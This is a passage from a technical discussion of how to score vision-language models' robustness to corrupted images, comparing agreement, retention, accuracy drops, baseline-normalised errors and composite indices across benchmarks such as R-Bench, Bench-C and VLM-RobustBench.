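Multiplying two partial scores can also lower the scores of long answers for differences that the damage didn't cause. For captions of images with low-strength damage, which is barely noticeable to a person, GPT-4o scored 0.424 against the references, but its product was 0.227. If its clean captions scored about the same as its corrupted ones, the agreement between its two captions of the same scene was just over half the maximum (0.227 / 0.424 = 0.54). Some of that gap must come from the model mentioning different details, which would happen without any damage.

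### The two invented models

Models A and B from the earlier example show how much these choices matter. Model A answered 70 questions correctly on both images and gave the same wrong answer twice on 3, so its agreement is 73%. Model B answered 45 correctly on both and repeated a wrong answer on 30, so its agreement is 75%.

Retention leaves out repeated mistakes by counting only the questions that the model got right on the clean images:

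retention = right on both / right on clean

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 73% | 75% |
| Share of the matching answers that are right | 96% | 60% |
| Retention | 70 / 90 = 77.8% | 45 / 60 = 75.0% |
| R-Bench's product, with right-or-wrong scores | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Model B has higher agreement than model A only because it repeats its wrong answers from the clean images on the corrupted ones. Agreement also falls when a wrong answer becomes right, which happens 9 times for B and 2 times for A.

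When every score is 0 or 1, R-Bench's product is 1 only if the clean answer is right and the corrupted answer matches it. Its average is therefore the share of questions the model gets right on both images, which equals clean accuracy times retention. This is 0.90 × 0.778 = 0.70 for model A and 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45 for model B. The models keep nearly the same fraction of their right answers, so almost all of the gap comes from their clean accuracy.

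Retention is the fairest of the three measures for comparing what models lose to corruption, but its denominator, the number of right answers on clean images, differs between models. B's 60 right answers may be on easier questions than A's 90, so a tester can compare the models on just the questions that both got right. Questions that don't need the image are a bigger problem. B gets 45 questions right with no image. If those are the same 45 that it still gets right after corruption, its retention is 75% even though it lost all 15 right answers that depended on the image. If A likewise keeps all 40 that it gets right without the image, it kept 30 of the 50 that needed the image, or 60%.

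### How much agreement is repeated error in Bench-C

The same thing happens with real models. In the Bench-C results of Sui and colleagues, the models were right on both images in 39.9% of the pairs and only on the clean one in 12.0%, so retention was 39.9 / (39.9 + 12.0), or about 77%. Average agreement across the 13 models was nearly the same, about 76%, but only 39.9 points of it came from right answers. The other 36 points, nearly half, came from models choosing the same wrong option twice. The questions are multiple choice, so some of these repeats happened by chance. The team also selected questions where corruption changes models' answers, so agreement would normally be higher.

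Emu3-Chat is the closest real equivalent of model B. It had the lowest clean accuracy of the 13 models, 35.2%, but its agreement was 79.6%, close to the highest, 80.0%. Since it got 31.1% right on the corrupted images, at least 48 points of its agreement must come from repeated mistakes. Qwen2.5-VL had the highest clean accuracy, 66.7%, but a lower agreement of 75.3%.

Agreement also misses changes that don't alter the final answer. For example, Bench-C found that answers that stayed right lost support, though the loss was small on average.

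Sui and colleagues also followed each question through all five severities and separated answers that a model lost temporarily from those it lost for good. In all 13 models, questions with temporary losses had, on average, more spread-out probabilities and a worse fit between confidence and correctness. So an answer that disappears at severity 2 and returns at severity 3 is probably less secure than one that never changed, although both count as agreement at severity 3.

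### Running the clean image twice

Many models choose each token at random, weighted by probability, so they can answer the same question about the same image differently. Suppose a model answers "bus" 70% of the time and "van" 30% of the time. Two independent answers match with a probability of

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

Even if corruption had no effect, agreement on this question would be only 58%. The tester therefore needs to run the clean images twice as a control and measure how often the two sets of answers agree. That rate is the practical ceiling for the corrupted images, although corruption can push agreement above it by making a model more predictable. If blur made this model always answer "bus", for example, agreement with the clean answer would rise to 70%.

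Model A's 73% agreement is hard to interpret without comparing two clean runs. If the clean runs agree on 98% of the questions, corruption explains 25 of the 27 points of disagreement, but if they agree on only 76%, it explains 3. Retention needs the same comparison, because a model with an 80% chance of being right on every question would keep only about 80% of its right answers on a second run with the same clean images.

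*Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) shows how much a model's answers can vary between runs on the same items. Three models trained for the study to grade handwritten exams each graded 291 items five times, with random sampling. Exact repeatability across the five runs was between 36.4% and 49.8%. Any two runs would agree more often than all five, but a tester who compared one clean run with one blurred run would still have attributed a lot of ordinary variation to the blur.

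A model's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change. For example, it could get 60 of 100 questions right in each of two runs, but lose 15 correct answers and gain 15 others in the second run, so its agreement would be at most 70%. *SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, found that its models' accuracy barely changed over three runs and concluded that one run is probably enough for large comparisons. That may be true for accuracy, but it doesn't show that the answers were stable. Accuracy isn't always stable, either. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.2%, 53.8% and 50.0% in three runs on *LED-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of engineering drawings.

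The tester can also turn sampling off, so that the model always takes the most probable token. Zhang and colleagues did this for MMCBench wherever they could, and Bench-C avoids sampling by reading the option probabilities. With sampling off, two clean runs should agree almost perfectly, so the control becomes uninformative, but the model may still be unstable. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran their models with sampling off and found one that changed its answer from "yes" to "no" when they shifted a picture of butterflies two pixels to the left.

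One study tested 27 small changes to each image, mostly shifts, padding, cropping, slight rescaling and rotation. Across five open models, these changed 4% to 9% of the answers to yes/no and two-option questions from NaturalBench, and for between a quarter and a half of the images, at least one change altered the answer. On TextVQA, which requires reading text in the image, shifting the image sideways by up to 16 pixels changed 12% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. If JPEG compression changed 10% of them, that would be little evidence of an effect specific to compression. A shifted copy of the clean image is therefore a better control when sampling is off.

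Either control should go through the same equivalence judge as the corrupted answers. The judge will also reject some matching answers in the control, so taking the difference between the two agreement rates removes part of the judge's error. The control adds only one run per model to the 95 corrupted runs that a test like Bench-C needs.

### Agreement as a warning when there are no labels

In everyday use, a system has no reference answers and often no clean image, only the user's photo. An operator can still degrade that photo slightly, ask again and see whether the answer changes. *VL-Uncertainty* (2024) blurs the image to several degrees, rephrases the question, and treats variation in the answers as a sign of hallucination, on the grounds that blur keeps the full content of the image. That is reasonable for light blur, but heavy blur can erase a shop sign, and then a changed answer may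 be sensible.

Rosenfeld and colleagues give the best evidence that agreement between answers is a useful signal. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Its accuracy was 88% on the 71% of questions where none of the changes to the image altered its answer, and 91% on the 43% where the answer also stayed the same when the question was rephrased or translated. These figures imply an accuracy of only about 56% on the questions where a change to the image did alter the answer, not much better than guessing between two options.

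Checking for agreement cannot find mistakes in answers that stay the same. The stable answers were wrong 12% of the time, and these wrong answers made up about 8.5% of all questions. The model's total error rate was 21.3%, so the method would have missed about 40% of its mistakes.

Small models can also help to monitor a larger one. The team recorded which questions kept the same answers in several open models, then used those records to train a simple classifier to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash would be right. At 92% precision, the classifier identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers, compared with 21% using Gemini's own confidence. Gemini was right 82% of the time overall, so 92% is a moderate improvement. Training the classifier required labelled answers, though the operator would need them only once.

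The signal's value depends on the model. Gautam and colleagues sampled repeated answers to both undistorted and distorted images, and measured how well variation in the answers identified those that a language model had marked as wrong. On the endoscopy questions, the AUROC was often between 0.85 and 0.89 for Qwen2.5-VL, but often between 0.52 and 0.60 for Med-Gemma, which is close to chance. In one of Qwen2.5-VL's best settings, variation on the undistorted image alone gave 0.876, and adding the distorted images raised this only to 0.891. Distortion helped Med-Gemma more in several settings. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 to 15 samples each for undistorted and distorted images, which still requires 20 to 30 extra queries per question.

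An operator can cut that cost by checking a random sample of questions and watching the agreement rate over time. If agreement on photos from one kind of phone falls from 90% to 75%, a person can look at those photos to find out what changed. The operator should also have a person mark some of the answers that stayed the same, because they can still be wrong. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, four of a vision model's five answers placed a woman behind a man, although the same model had described the two as walking arm in arm.

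## Computing the drop: points, ratios and normalised scores

After marking every answer, the tester has one accuracy for the clean images and one for each corruption at each severity. To combine these into a single robustness score, the tester must decide how to compare each accuracy on corrupted images with the clean accuracy, and how to average the comparisons.

### Seven scores from the same results

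The simplest score is the corrupted accuracy itself. Six others compare it with something else:

drop = clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy

relative drop = drop / clean accuracy

accuracy ratio = corrupted accuracy / clean accuracy

drop over visual gain = drop / (clean accuracy − no-image baseline)

corruption error = error rate on corrupted images / a baseline model's error rate on them

relative corruption error = rise in error rate / a baseline model's rise in error rate

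The error rate is 100% minus the accuracy, so the rise in error rate equals the drop in accuracy. The table shows all seven scores for the two invented models. Model A scores 90% on clean images and 72% on corrupted ones, and model B scores 60% and 54%. The last two rows use model B as the baseline.

| Score | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted accuracy | How often is the model right on damaged images? | 72% | 54% |
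| Drop | How many points does the damage cost? | 18 | 6 |
| Relative drop | What share of its clean accuracy does it lose? | 20% | 10% |
| Accuracy ratio | What share does it keep? | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Drop over visual gain | How much of the benefit of seeing the image does it lose? | 36% | 40% |
| Corruption error | How do its errors compare with the baseline model's? | 61% | 100% |
| Relative corruption error | How does its drop compare with the baseline model's? | 300% | 100% |

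Someone choosing a model for blurry photos needs to compare accuracy on the corrupted images, where model A is clearly better. The drop shows how many more answers would be right with sharp photos, about 18 in 100 for model A but only 6 for model B.

The relative drop can be smaller than 1 minus retention because it also includes questions the model gets right only on the corrupted images. Model B's retention is 75%, so it lost a quarter of its right answers, but 9 such questions bring its relative drop down to 10%.

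Papers also use the name "relative robustness" for three different quantities, so a reported value means little without its formula. Sui and colleagues use it for the accuracy ratio and cite R-Bench, but in R-Bench Li and colleagues use it for their product of clean score and answer agreement. Model B scores higher on the ratio (0.90 to 0.80), while model A scores higher on the product (0.70 to 0.45). *MultiBench* (2021), a benchmark for models that combine several kinds of data, uses the name for a model's accuracy on imperfect data compared with a baseline model's.

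### Why dividing by visual gain changes the order

The relative drop and the drop over visual gain have the same numerator. The denominator is the clean accuracy for the relative drop, and the clean accuracy minus the no-image baseline for the drop over visual gain.

Model A loses 18 of the 50 points that depend on seeing the image, and model B loses 6 of its 15. The relative drop makes model B look more robust because it also counts the 45 points that model B scores without the image, which blur could hardly have affected.

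The new order depends on two questions in the run without images, though. If model B had got 43 right in that run instead of 45, its visual gain would be 17 points and its score 35%, and it would again look slightly more robust than model A.

Shi and colleagues' RRM subtracts chance accuracy instead of the no-image baseline. They found that corrupting the image and the text barely lowered accuracy in absolute terms but removed much of the accuracy above chance.

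### Comparing with a baseline model

Some corruptions are harder than others; fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. To account for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced the two scores that use a baseline model. For each corruption, they add up a model's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions, so AlexNet's mCE is 100%.

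ResNet-50, a later classifier, had a clean error rate of 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mCE was 76.7%, so it also made fewer errors on corrupted images. Its mean *relative* corruption error was 105.0%, so corruption raised its error rate slightly more than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that corruption robustness had barely changed between the two models, and that the lower mCE mostly reflected better accuracy.

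The same thing seems to happen with vision-language models. Saxena and colleagues computed the mCE of their nine main models on MMBench, with Gemma-3-12B as the baseline because it had the lowest clean accuracy. Qwen3-VL-30B had the best mCE, 62.9%. But its clean error rate was 9.3% and Gemma's was 14.7%, which is already a ratio of 63%. For each of the other seven models, the mCE is also within about seven points of the ratio of its clean error rate to Gemma's, so a tester could have predicted most of the mCE ranking from clean error rates alone.

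Relative corruption error avoids this problem but is unstable when the baseline model's score barely drops. High-severity JPEG compression lowered MMBench scores by an average of 0.31 points for the three Qwen models and 0.63 points for the three InternVL models. With the Qwen average as the baseline, the InternVL models would have a relative corruption error of about 200%, even though the two drops differ by roughly three questions out of 869.

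### When the visual gain is small

Dividing the drop by visual gain has a similar weakness. Qwen3-VL-4B has a visual gain of roughly 48 points on MMBench and 7 on MMMU-Pro, so one lost point is about 2% of the gain on MMBench and 14% on MMMU-Pro.

Averaged over the 133 corrupted settings, Qwen3-VL-4B's drop over visual gain on MMMU-Pro was −6.8%, which would mean that corruption helped it. But its score rose by only half a point, probably because of reshuffled guesses. On MMBench, the same half-point rise would have been −1%.

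The visual gain is itself an estimate. If removing the images changed whether the model was right on a fifth of the 532 MMMU-Pro questions, sampling error alone would make a gain of 7.1 points uncertain by nearly four points either way. A one-point drop could then be anywhere from 9% to 30% of the true gain.

On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 7.1 points higher with clean images than with no images. Two high-severity corruptions, an elastic distortion and "upsample", which resizes the image by interpolation, each lowered its score by 7.4 points, more than 100% of that gain. Saxena and colleagues call them "truly adversarial" because the model did worse with the damaged image than with none, but the difference was one or two questions.

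On MMBench, all nine visual gains are large, so dividing each model's drop by its gain is safe. The gains are also nearly equal, so the division barely changes the models' order. The normalised score is most useful when every gain is large and the gains differ widely between models. A tester can set a minimum gain, say 20 points, and report only the plain drop for models below it.

### Averages and worst cases

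A mean over 133 settings can hide severe failures in some of them. This table shows MMBench results for the nine models. The average drop is the published ratio of mean drop to visual gain, multiplied by the visual gain. A severe failure is a setting in which a model loses more than a tenth of its clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average drop | Worst drop | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
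| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 1.9 | 26.3 | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 2.5 | 30.2 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 | 29.4 | 3.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 | 30.5 | 9.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 3.3 | 31.7 | 8.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 2.7 | 29.4 | 9.0% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 2.4 | 33.1 | 4.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 | 33.9 | 4.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 2.8 | 32.1 | 8.3% |

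The nine models lose two or three points on average and about thirty in the worst case, which was "upsample" at high severity for all of them. Molmo2-8B has the third-smallest average drop but the largest worst-case drop. The worst case is the better guide for a tester who knows that an app will resize every photo, while the average suits an unpredictable mixture of corruptions.

The worst-case drop is the largest of 133 noisy numbers, so it tends to overstate the damage a little. This hardly matters for a 30-point drop, but it matters more on MMMU-Pro, where the worst drops of the two Molmo models were only 5.6 points.

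The rate of severe failures lies between the two, but it depends on the threshold. A threshold of a tenth of Gemma's clean accuracy is 8.5 points on MMBench and 3.3 on MMMU-Pro. With that threshold, Gemma failed severely in 8.3% of the settings on MMBench and 27.1% on MMMU-Pro. With a fixed threshold of 10 points, the rates were 6.8% and 0%.

The average also depends on which corruptions the benchmark includes. In VLM-RobustBench, 30 of the 133 settings change brightness, contrast or colour, and only 6 apply JPEG compression or pixelation. Each graded corruption counts three times, once per severity level, and each on-off change counts once.

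Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness with weights that approximate how often each corruption occurs in the real world, but their mCE gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. The choice of weights can greatly change the average drop. At high severity, the Qwen models lost 0.31 points to JPEG compression and 28.65 to "upsample". The average is 14.5 points with equal weights, but 0.6 if 99 photos in 100 have only JPEG compression and the other has only "upsample".

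A second version of the paper, for the ICML 2026 conference, extends the test to 15 models, including the proprietary GPT-5.4-mini. Saxena and colleagues report the same main findings, with drops of up to 34 points.

### Severity labels don't order difficulty

Averaging over severities assumes that "low" means roughly the same thing for every corruption. It doesn't, as the 8.1 points lost to light frosted-glass blur and the 1.6 lost to heavy darkening showed. These are the average drops on MMBench, in points, for the three Qwen models:

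| Corruption | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Upsample" | 2.31 | 13.05 | 28.65 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.78 | 6.02 | 25.32 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 6.96 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| JPEG compression | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

Frosted-glass blur lowers scores the most of the four at low severity, but much less than the first two at high severity. Its effect shrinks as the severity label rises, and the InternVL models show the same pattern, with drops of 9.81, 8.28 and 7.11 points. The levels differ in the width of the smoothing. Frosted-glass blur also shuffles neighbouring pixels, so stronger smoothing may hide some of the jagged edges that the shuffling leaves, though the paper doesn't test this.

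Within most corruptions, severity is still a reasonably good guide to the size of the drop. On MMBench, the mean drop divided by visual gain rose from 1.6% at low severity to 4.0% and 9.7% at the next two levels. However, Saxena and colleagues found that a model lost more at one level than at the next level up in 30.2% of model-corruption pairs on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro.

Those rates overstate the problem, because they include reversals that come down to a single question. If a corruption had no effect and the three drops were just noise, they would come out in the wrong order five times in six. The 56.1% on MMMU-Pro therefore probably reflects both real reversals, like that of frosted-glass blur, and the many corruptions that have little effect there.

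Testers can avoid part of the problem by reporting each corruption separately at each severity level before averaging. An average over "high severity" mixes corruptions that lower the score by 29 points with others that barely lower it.

### When corruption raises accuracy

A drop is negative when the model does better on the damaged images. The drop is the difference between two flows, the right answers that became wrong and the wrong answers that became right:

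drop = share right only on clean − share right only on corrupted

The drop in points is the percentage of answers that corruption turns from right to wrong, minus the percentage it turns from wrong to right. For model A this is 20 − 2 = 18 points, and for model B it is 15 − 9 = 6. In VLM-RobustBench, high-severity corruptions turned 6.33% of MMBench answers from right to wrong and 1.78% from wrong to right. On MMMU-Pro, the figures were 4.47% and 2.82%. When the two percentages are nearly equal, chance can easily make the difference negative.

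Xing and colleagues argue that some gains are real. They tested three open models on images with noise, motion blur, defocus blur, snow or fog. On MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, the scores were:

| Model | Clean | Noise | Motion blur | Defocus blur | Snow | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.3 | 24.2 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 26.5 | 29.8 | 25.2 | 25.7 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
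| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.6 | 57.5 | 56.6 | 56.5 | 52.9 | 61.6 |

LLaVA-1.5 gained 1.08 points on average and scored higher under all five degradations. These gains are weaker evidence than five independent results, because they all use the same clean score. If that score was slightly low by chance, every degraded version would look like an improvement. MathVista's usual test subset has 1,000 questions, so 1.08 points is about 11 questions.

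Qwen2.5-VL, which is far better at the task, lost 4.6 points on average and did not gain under any of the five degradations. On TextVQA, all three models lost accuracy under every degradation, and defocus blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score from 77.89 to 54.18. The gains appear where the models are weak or the image matters less, which suggests that much of the "paradox" comes from guesses changing at random. LLaVA-1.6's 4.2-point gain under fog is harder to explain this way.

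Xing and colleagues offer a different explanation, that damage can make a model concentrate on the important parts of an image. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and measured how widely the model spread its attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the image influences the answer. The spread generally shrank as the damage increased. But a narrower focus helps only if it falls on the right region. On the ScienceQA questions with images, LLaVA-1.5's score rose under noise and blur but fell by more than a point under snow and fog.

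Some rows of the same table are suspicious. Qwen2.5-VL scored exactly 0.00 on those ScienceQA questions in all five cases where the team first cleaned up the degraded images with restoration software. Random guessing on multiple-choice questions would score above zero, so something in the processing probably failed. Testers should check the raw answers behind a 100% drop before including it in an average.

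Negative drops should stay in the average with their sign. Suppose a corruption has no real effect and the measured drop is equally likely to be +1 or −1 point. The average drop is then 0, but replacing negative drops with 0 raises it to half a point, so a harmless corruption appears to lower the model's score.

### Scores based on the whole curve

With several severities, a tester can also describe the shape of the curve. *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) has several measures for this, including "first drop", the relative rise in error from the clean images to the lowest severity. If model A's error rose from 10% to 13% and model B's from 40% to 43%, their first drops would be 30% and 7.5%, although both lost three points. Dividing by the clean error makes the same loss look larger for a more accurate model, much as dividing by a small visual gain does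 for a model that barely uses the image.

Its "error rate" is the slope of the best-fitting line through the errors at each severity. For the InternVL models under frosted-glass blur, a line fitted to the three severities falls by 1.35 points per level, which looks like improvement. If the clean images are included as level 0, the line rises by about 2 points per level, so a reported slope needs to come with the level at which the fit starts.

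Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Res-Bench*, tested eight models on 1,200 questions with each image at 12 resolutions, from 112 to 1,344 pixels along the longer side. They add up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring resolutions, ignoring the sign, and call the sum the absolute continuous error, or ACE. The relative continuous error, or RCE, divides it by the average accuracy:

ACE = Σ |accuracy at next resolution − accuracy at this resolution|

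RCE = ACE / average accuracy

Saxena and colleagues also abbreviate their drop over visual gain as RCE, and the two have nothing in common except that lower is better. These are the results for four of the models, with accuracies in percent and ACE in points:

| Model | Accuracy at 112 pixels | Accuracy at 1,344 pixels | ACE | RCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2 | 59.9 | 29.9 | 0.547 |
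| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 36.3 | 58.5 | 22.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 56.7 | 15.7 | 0.299 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 33.3 | 40.4 | 10.9 | 0.282 |

Qwen2.5-VL has the worst RCE of the eight models and mPLUG-Owl3 has the best, yet Qwen2.5-VL was more accurate than mPLUG-Owl3 at all 12 resolutions. Res-Bench attributes mPLUG-Owl3's good scores to its narrow range of accuracy, not to real robustness.

This happens because ACE counts steady improvement and erratic jumps alike. MiniCPM's accuracy never fell as the resolution rose, so its ACE is the difference between its last and first scores, 58.5 − 36.3 = 22.2. It comes third from last on RCE even though its accuracy behaved as it should. Subtracting each model's last-minus-first difference from its ACE and halving the result gives the total of its falls in accuracy: 3.1 points for Qwen2.5-VL, 1.9 for mPLUG-Owl3, 0.7 for GPT-4o and 0 for MiniCPM. A tester who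 wants to measure instability can report this total and give the overall drop separately.

### Scores that add several effects together

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, combine four kinds of damage into one Robustness Corruption Index, or RCI. They tested seven models on multiple-choice questions about chemistry and mathematics, with blurred, faded, cropped or rotated images. With equal weights, the index is

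RCI = (relative drop + calibration change + loss of variety + failure score) / 4

The calibration change is the absolute difference in expected calibration error between clean and corrupted images, so an improvement also counts as damage. The loss of variety measures whether the model starts choosing the same few letters for every question. The failure score is the chance that a right answer becomes wrong, weighted by the type of mistake. If a model gives no confidence values, the index averages the other three terms.

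The resulting RCI is hard to interpret. On ScienceQA's chemistry questions, LLaVA-NeXT scored 39.36% on the clean images and averaged the same on the corrupted ones, so its RCI of 0.182 must reflect something other than lost accuracy. GPT-4.1 lost almost five points but got a better (lower) RCI of 0.100.

On MMJEE, a set of questions based on an Indian entrance exam, Claude Opus 4.7 got every clean question wrong. Its relative drop is undefined because its clean accuracy is zero, but it has an RCI of 0.298, slightly better than the 0.312 of GPT-4.1, which had the joint highest clean accuracy at only 21.74%. The clean scores are all multiples of 1/46, which suggests that the set has 46 questions and that GPT-4.1 got 10 of them right. Gemini 3.5 Flash seems to have got 3 right, so a single changed answer would move its relative drop by 33 points.

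Rehman and Shafique tried other weights and found that the scores stayed correlated at about 0.95 to 0.99. The choice of weights therefore matters little, but the correlation doesn't show that the sum measures robustness.

Their second index, T-RCI, scores a model as more and more of the image is cropped from one side. It replaces the calibration term with a term for sudden falls in accuracy between steps and a term equal to the severity of the crop, which is the same for every model. In their example, a model keeps giving the right answer to a chemistry question while its T-RCI rises from 0.00 to 0.15, which they interpret as instability that appears before any error. With five equal weights, a crop severity of 0.6 contributes 0.6 / 5 = 0.12, so most of that rise would come from the cropping and not from the model. Removing the crop term left the overall trends nearly unchanged, with a correlation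 of about 0.95, so the comparisons between models may still hold, but the claim of early warning probably doesn't.

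## How the choice of score changes which models look robust

Some benchmarks publish more than one score for the same answers, which shows how much a model's rank changes when only the score changes. In R-Bench and Bench-C, some models near the top of one ranking are near the bottom of another. Some of these changes reflect how the models behave, but much of the difference comes from how the scores are calculated or from chance.

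### Two rankings in R-Bench

Li and colleagues give each of their 20 models a corrupted-image score, which compares its answers with the references, and a relative score, which multiplies clean score by answer agreement. These are the 11 models with the highest corrupted-image scores:

| Model | Corrupted-image score | Rank | Relative score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.635 | 1 | 0.491 | 1 |
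| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.572 | 2 | 0.430 | 4 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.571 | 3 | 0.422 | 6 |
| InternLM-XComposer2 | 0.564 | 4 | 0.440 | 2 |
| InternVL2 | 0.561 | 5 | 0.419 | 7 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.550 | 6 | 0.402 | 10 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.545 | 7 | 0.413 | 8 |
| MiniCPM | 0.541 | 8 | 0.368 | 17 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.539 | 9 | 0.405 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.538 | 10 | 0.425 | 5 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 0.531 | 11 | 0.436 | 3 |

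All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the table is more useful for comparing the scores than for choosing a model.

Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between the two scores is 0.81, but much of this comes from the extremes, since GPT-4o is first and VisualGLM last on both scores. Among the ten models ranked 2nd to 11th on corrupted images, the correlation is only 0.18.

MiniCPM and mPLUG-Owl3 move the furthest, and the multiple-choice results partly explain why. For multiple-choice questions, the relative score is the share a model got right on both the clean and the corrupted image. Subtracting it from the corrupted-image score leaves the share the model got right only on the corrupted image, which was about 14% for MiniCPM and 6% for mPLUG-Owl3. The two models did almost equally well on corrupted images (0.639 and 0.642), but more of MiniCPM's score came from questions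 it had got wrong on the clean images, which the relative score doesn't count.

With 495 questions in each format, the standard error of an overall R-Bench score, meaning the typical error from sampling these questions rather than others, is at most about 0.013. GPT-4o's lead of 0.063 on corrupted images and the gap of 0.068 between mPLUG-Owl3 and MiniCPM on the relative score are therefore real, but the gap of 0.010 between mPLUG-Owl3 and MiniCPM on corrupted images could easily be chance. Li and colleagues average the two scores for their final ranking, in which InternLM-XComposer2 beats GPT-4 Turbo to second place by 0.0005, effectively a tie.

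### Changing the questions instead of the score

Two models can also swap places when the answer format changes, even if the scoring method stays the same. On R-Bench's relative score, averaged over the three corruption strengths, Qwen2-VL ranked 3rd on multiple choice (0.616) and LLaVA-1.5 ranked 19th (0.395). On short answers, Qwen2-VL ranked 18th (0.392) and LLaVA-1.5 ranked 7th (0.492).

This doesn't prove that the format caused the swap, because R-Bench uses different questions for each format. The short-answer questions may suit LLaVA-1.5 better. On those questions, the two models' corrupted-image scores were close, at 0.576 for Qwen2-VL and 0.598 for LLaVA-1.5, so most of the gap comes from clean scores or agreement. The marking could also matter, since a judge that gives partial credit might have marked down Qwen2-VL's agreement if its wording varied more. A tester can separate format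 from content by asking the same questions in both formats, as Piercy and colleagues did with video. Even within multiple choice, the layout of the options can move a model from second last to first.

Saxena and colleagues' results show a similar swap between question sets. By average drop relative to visual gain, Qwen3-VL-30B ranked first of nine models for robustness on MMBench but seventh on MMMU-Pro, where it had the largest visual gain. Qwen3-VL-4B ranked first on MMMU-Pro, but it had the smallest visual gain on that set and so had little gain to lose.

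### Bench-C: the most accurate model has the largest drop

Sui and colleagues report more scores than the other benchmarks do, all from the same 849 multiple-choice questions. The table lists their 13 models in order of clean accuracy. Accuracy and agreement are percentages, and drops are in points. RAS is the team's score for how well a model's confidence matches its correctness, and higher is better. The last column compares each model's accuracy on corrupted images with the accuracy expected from its clean accuracy, as explained below.

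| Model | Clean | Corrupted | Drop | Agreement | RAS | Against prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.7 | 55.2 | 11.5 | 75.3 | −0.118 | −1.0 |
| Kimi-VL | 63.0 | 53.4 | 9.6 | 77.8 | −0.098 | 0.0 |
| Phi-4 | 60.4 | 50.6 | 9.8 | 75.9 | −0.101 | −0.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 59.4 | 50.4 | 8.9 | 79.8 | −0.088 | −0.1 |
| SAIL-VL | 58.0 | 51.7 | 6.3 | 75.7 | −0.073 | +2.3 |
| Molmo | 56.5 | 49.4 | 7.2 | 78.8 | −0.079 | +1.1 |
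| Idefics3 | 56.1 | 46.6 | 9.4 | 70.7 | −0.101 | −1.4 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 46.5 | 41.6 | 4.9 | 80.0 | −0.049 | +1.1 |
| Eagle-X5 | 45.1 | 38.3 | 6.9 | 74.3 | −0.075 | −1.1 |
| Falcon2 | 44.1 | 40.0 | 4.0 | 73.7 | −0.058 | +1.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 42.8 | 36.7 | 6.1 | 75.4 | −0.073 | −0.9 |
| Monkey | 41.7 | 36.5 | 5.2 | 73.9 | −0.068 | −0.2 |
| Emu3 | 35.2 | 31.1 | 4.1 | 79.6 | −0.057 | −0.5 |

Qwen2.5-VL is the best model on corrupted images and the worst by drop, accuracy ratio and RAS. Falcon2 has the smallest drop and the best accuracy ratio, but its agreement is second lowest, with more than a quarter of its answers changing under corruption. Its drop is small because its recoveries offset many of its losses. mPLUG-Owl3 has the best agreement and the best RAS.

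The ranking by corrupted accuracy is nearly the reverse of the ranking by drop, with a rank correlation of −0.77. Dividing by clean accuracy only partly fixes this, since the correlation between corrupted accuracy and the accuracy ratio is still −0.48.

### Why better models tend to lose more

A model can only lose answers that it had right. If its clean accuracy is p, corruption spoils a share L of its right answers, and it recovers a share R of its wrong ones, then

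drop = p × L − (1 − p) × R

Raising p increases the first term and shrinks the second, so the drop grows even if L and R stay the same. Across all of Bench-C, L was 23.2% and R was 10.0%. A model with exactly these rates would lose 12.1 points starting from Qwen2.5-VL's clean accuracy and 4.6 points starting from Falcon2's. The actual drops were 11.5 and 4.0, so nearly all of the difference between them would be expected from the two models' clean accuracies.

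The invented models A and B show the same effect. They have similar retention (77.8% and 75.0%) and recover similar shares of their wrong answers (20% and 22.5%). But A's drop is three times as large as B's. If B had A's clean accuracy and kept its own retention and recovery rates, it would lose about 20 points, slightly more than A's 18.

This calculation assumes that the rates stay the same as a model improves. They might not, because the extra questions that a better model answers correctly are probably harder, and corrupting the images may more easily make those answers wrong.

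### Comparing models of equal clean accuracy

The most direct fix is to compare models with similar clean accuracy. Idefics3 and Molmo scored 56.1% and 56.5% on clean images, but Idefics3 lost 9.4 points and Molmo lost 7.2. Eagle-X5 and Falcon2 are one point apart on clean images, but Eagle-X5 lost 6.9 points and Falcon2 lost 4.0.

When no equally accurate rival exists, a tester can estimate how one would do. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the result effective robustness:

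effective robustness = corrupted accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

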